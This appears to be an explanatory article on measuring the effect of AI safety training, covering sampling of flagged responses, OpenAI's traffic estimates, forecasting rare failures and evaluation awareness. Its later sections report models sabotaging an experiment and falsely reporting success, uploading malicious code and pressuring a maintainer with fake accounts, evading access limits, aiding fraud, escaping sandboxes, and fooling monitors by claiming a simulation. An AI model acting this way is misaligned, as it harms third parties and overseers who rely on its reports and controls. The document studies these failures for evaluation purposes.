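If people label every flagged response, they find 90 harmful ones from the old version and 45 from the new one, which is a convincing difference. This takes about 20,000 labels instead of 940,000, but it misses the harmful responses that the classifier passed, which are hard to count. The old version has 10 of them, and a random check of 10,000 passed responses would almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with about 300 missed responses, so the true total could be anywhere from 90 to almost 400.

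A better method is to review a larger share of the responses that the classifier scores high, then weight each harmful response by the number of responses it represents. If people review one in 100 responses in the middle range of scores, a harmful one found there counts as 100. The estimate is right on average but can vary widely between samples. In a low range where people review one response in 1,000, a single harmful one adds 1,000 to a total that would otherwise be about 90. A developer should therefore report a confidence interval and how much of the estimate comes from just a few harmful responses.

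### OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both test results and estimates from real traffic for an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated the model to respond better to people in distress and deployed the update on October 3, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It compared the new model with the August 15 version of GPT-5 by estimating the change in real traffic and by running an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

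| Area | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | Undesired responses, automated test | Fall compared with GPT-4o, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |

In the automated test, undesired responses fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, a larger improvement than the traffic estimates suggest in two of the three areas. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw undesired responses, which may have put the old model at a disadvantage, as in the Phi-3 comparison.

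All three methods showed improvement, which is decent evidence that the responses got better by OpenAI's standard. They don't test that standard independently, because the same written guides to good and bad responses shaped both the training and the measurement. The clinicians who rated responses belonged to a group that also wrote ideal responses, and they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

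OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model answered one in ten of those messages badly, that would be one bad response per 100,000 messages overall. Even eliminating such failures would barely change an average over all traffic, so a developer has to measure serious topics separately.

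OpenAI warns that its prevalence estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. To make the same point about false positives as the example above, it compares its detection system to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It gives no margins of error for the estimated falls in traffic, which depend on that detection system.

### What else can lower the rate in traffic

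Around the time of the update, OpenAI also redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the 65% fall for self-harm and suicide to both the new model and additional safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the training alone.

Changes in what users talk about can also change the rate of bad responses. If a model responds badly in 20% of severe conversations and 2% of mild ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the overall rate is 11%. If a news story then prompts many more people to raise the subject casually, so that four in five conversations are mild, the rate falls to 5.6% even though the model hasn't changed.

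Random assignment can separate these causes. The developer randomly gives each user the old or new version, over the same weeks and with the same filters and product design. News stories and changes in the user base then affect both groups alike, so a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the model. To measure a filter's effect, the developer can also randomize which users get the filter, which produces four groups. The developer should assign versions by user rather than by message, and treat each user's messages as a cluster in the analysis.

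The percentage of responses that are harmful can fall even when the same number of people get harmful help. Suppose 100 users ask the old version for something harmful and 10 get it, a rate of 10%. The new version also gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 users, but its refusals are curt, so the other 90 rephrase and are refused again. That makes 10 harmful responses out of 190, or 5.3%. Counting users who received at least one harmful response avoids this error.

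A developer may not want to keep half its users on a model it believes handles suicidal people worse. It can instead release the update to everyone over a few weeks, in random order, and compare users who already have it with those who are still waiting. It can also change one component at a time in internal tests. In a 2026 follow-up on risks that become clear only over time, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's responses with and without a feature called safety summaries. It found that users had no meaningful preference between the two in everyday chats. This comparison is a useful check for side effects, but it doesn't measure harm in real use.

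### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A model that passes a test of 1,000 prompts may fail after release simply because millions of users send more unusual prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this risk from the small test.

The method estimates each prompt's probability of drawing a harmful response, even when that probability is too low to show up in one or two tries. It then measures how quickly the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of drawing a harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, and the method assumes that it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000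 prompts would then have a chance of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

Jones and colleagues give each prompt the score −log(−log h(p)). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

To check the forecasts, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error, and it happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts, not only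 the worst ones.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of a single harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute. A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt had more than a 50% chance of success 75% of the time.

A forecast with an error of up to tenfold is accurate enough to give useful warning that a failure will probably appear after release, but far too imprecise to confirm that a round of safety fine-tuning cut a risk by half. It can still be useful in a before-and-after comparison, because a round may lower the average risk by fixing common failures while leaving the worst prompts as dangerous as before. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. For example,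 if each of a million responses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, about ten harmful responses can be expected.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in real use come from the same distribution. The experiments ensured this by using one model and one instruction to generate all the prompts about a given substance. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release. This should work reasonably well for ordinary users, but attackers change their prompts in response to the model, and people find new uses for more capable models. The largest forecasts also covered only about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas a popular service may handle billions of prompts.

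### Whether the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could also explain a lower harmful response rate after training. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response when it recognises a test, and gives one 10% of the time otherwise. Before a round of training it recognises 20% of the test prompts as tests, and afterwards it recognises 60%. The measured rate falls from 8% to 4%, but in real use, where the prompts don't look like tests, the rate stays at 10%.

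Many models write out their reasoning and sometimes mention that a situation looks like a test, so a developer can compare responses with and without such remarks. In the example, the rate among responses without them would be 10% for both versions, which would reveal the problem.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for a simulated AI lab, where the model works as a research agent on an experiment it has already objected to. In 11 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment, for example by replacing a key file with zeros and then reporting success. In 12 of the 20 runs, the model wrote that the scenario might be a test. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to show whether suspecting a test raised the sabotage rate, lowered it or made no difference.

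Such remarks are also an unreliable guide to what drives a model's behaviour. In one of the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from points within it. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

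A developer could give the old and new versions of the model the same prompts with and without signs of a test. This is a better check than sorting responses by what the model wrote about being tested, because only the signs of a test change. If the gap in harmful outputs between the two conditions grows after training, some of the apparent improvement probably comes from recognising tests.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In a 2025 study of simulated blackmail and similar misconduct, Anthropic found that its model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. The security incidents suggest the opposite. When Anthropic recreated their conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and in every one of those runs it treated at least part of the situation as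 fake. Both patterns make sense, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well if it expects to be graded, but less reason to hold back if it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it did so in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of them, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI replayed the exercise in simulation (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

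The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Results from Anthropic's own simulation partly support the training explanation. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs. They were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the situation was simulated, and less likely to do harm even when they did reach that conclusion. But the two newer models did harm only in runs where they called the environment fake, which it was, so their behaviour in a real system that they took to be real remains uncertain.

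Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a good reason not to dismiss harmful behaviour just because the model called the situation a simulation. In their replays, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Harmful actions in a test are therefore still evidence of a problem. If a model has recognised the test, its good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety.

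### Tests built from real conversations

Prompts from real use should be harder for a model to recognise as a test, and they are also more likely to cover situations that test writers would not think of. For its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI built a set of long conversations based on real-world scenarios that it had selected as likely to go wrong. It estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on them. Like the results of GPT-6 Astra's main safety test, this figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic, because OpenAI chose hard cases.

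Anthropic did something similar with agents. It cut off the transcripts of three of its security incidents, each just before a harmful step, and had several models choose the next step. The table shows how often each model avoided the harmful step.

| Transcript | Model that wrote it | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 incident | about 23% | 100% | about 85% |
| Internal research model incident | near 0% | near 0% | about 75% |
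| Opus 4.7 incident | about 17% | just under 50% | about 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back much more often than the original models on all three transcripts. Opus 5 held back every time on one transcript and almost never on another, so a developer who had replayed only one transcript could have concluded either that it reliably holds back or that it rarely does. The three transcripts count as only three clusters, however many times each model answers.

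The replays also show how much a single outcome can depend on chance. In the real incident, the internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns. Mythos 5 went ahead in the real incident, but not in about 23% of its reruns.

Like replays of recorded chats, this method misses any improvement that would have kept a newer model from reaching that point. A safer model might also continue a plan because it appears to have already started it. Anthropic warns that one step taken this way does not reliably show how a model would behave from the beginning.

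Real conversations contain personal details, so a developer usually can't publish them for outsiders to check, and rewriting them to remove those details may make them sound artificial. Records also become outdated as models gain new abilities. For example, conversations collected before a model could browse the web contain no requests for it to do so.

### What incidents add

Incidents can reveal failures that no test set covered. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that nobody had asked Claude to take: it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. A test made up of harmful requests could not have caught these actions,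 because the harm came from how the model carried out an acceptable task.

Researchers can also look for such failures deliberately. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder who is closing his company gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a series of routine-looking office tasks. The model emails 11 investors about their final payout, although the files include instructions for the founder to wait for his lawyer's approval. It then helps explain away an investor's doubts and deletes the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. It refuses only when he asks it to rewrite the board minutes. Most of these requests would look harmless as single prompts because the evidence of fraud is in the company's files.

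The researchers ran each model 20 times on each scenario they measured, and they warn against using the results to rank models. If a model fails in 5 of 20 runs, its true failure rate on that scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. They had also refined the sabotage scenario against particular models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model, including a later release of Gemini, may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would make it fail. Researchers testing a later Gemini would need to search again for scenarios that make it fail.

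Counts of real incidents are even harder to compare. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Those figures would help, but they wouldn't produce a meaningful rate. Anthropic's four earlier security incidents comprised seven runs, and its widest search covered 481 million transcripts. That is about one run in 70 million, but most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity to break into a real system. In the institute's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%). That rate doesn't describe ordinary use either, because the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off (UK AISI, *Incident Report*).

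The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth only after coming across a batch that search had missed. Automated monitors can miss incidents as well. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning did not catch the Mythos 5 incident because they, too, treated the model's claims about a simulation as true.

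The number of incidents can also fall for reasons other than training. After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. That should reduce incidents of this kind whether or not the next model is safer.

Incident counts don't compare models under the same conditions, so incidents are more useful for comparing versions once a developer turns them into tests to run on every version. Anthropic built several scenarios from its incidents and made them a standard part of testing before release. In one, the model can't finish its task without probing or breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.
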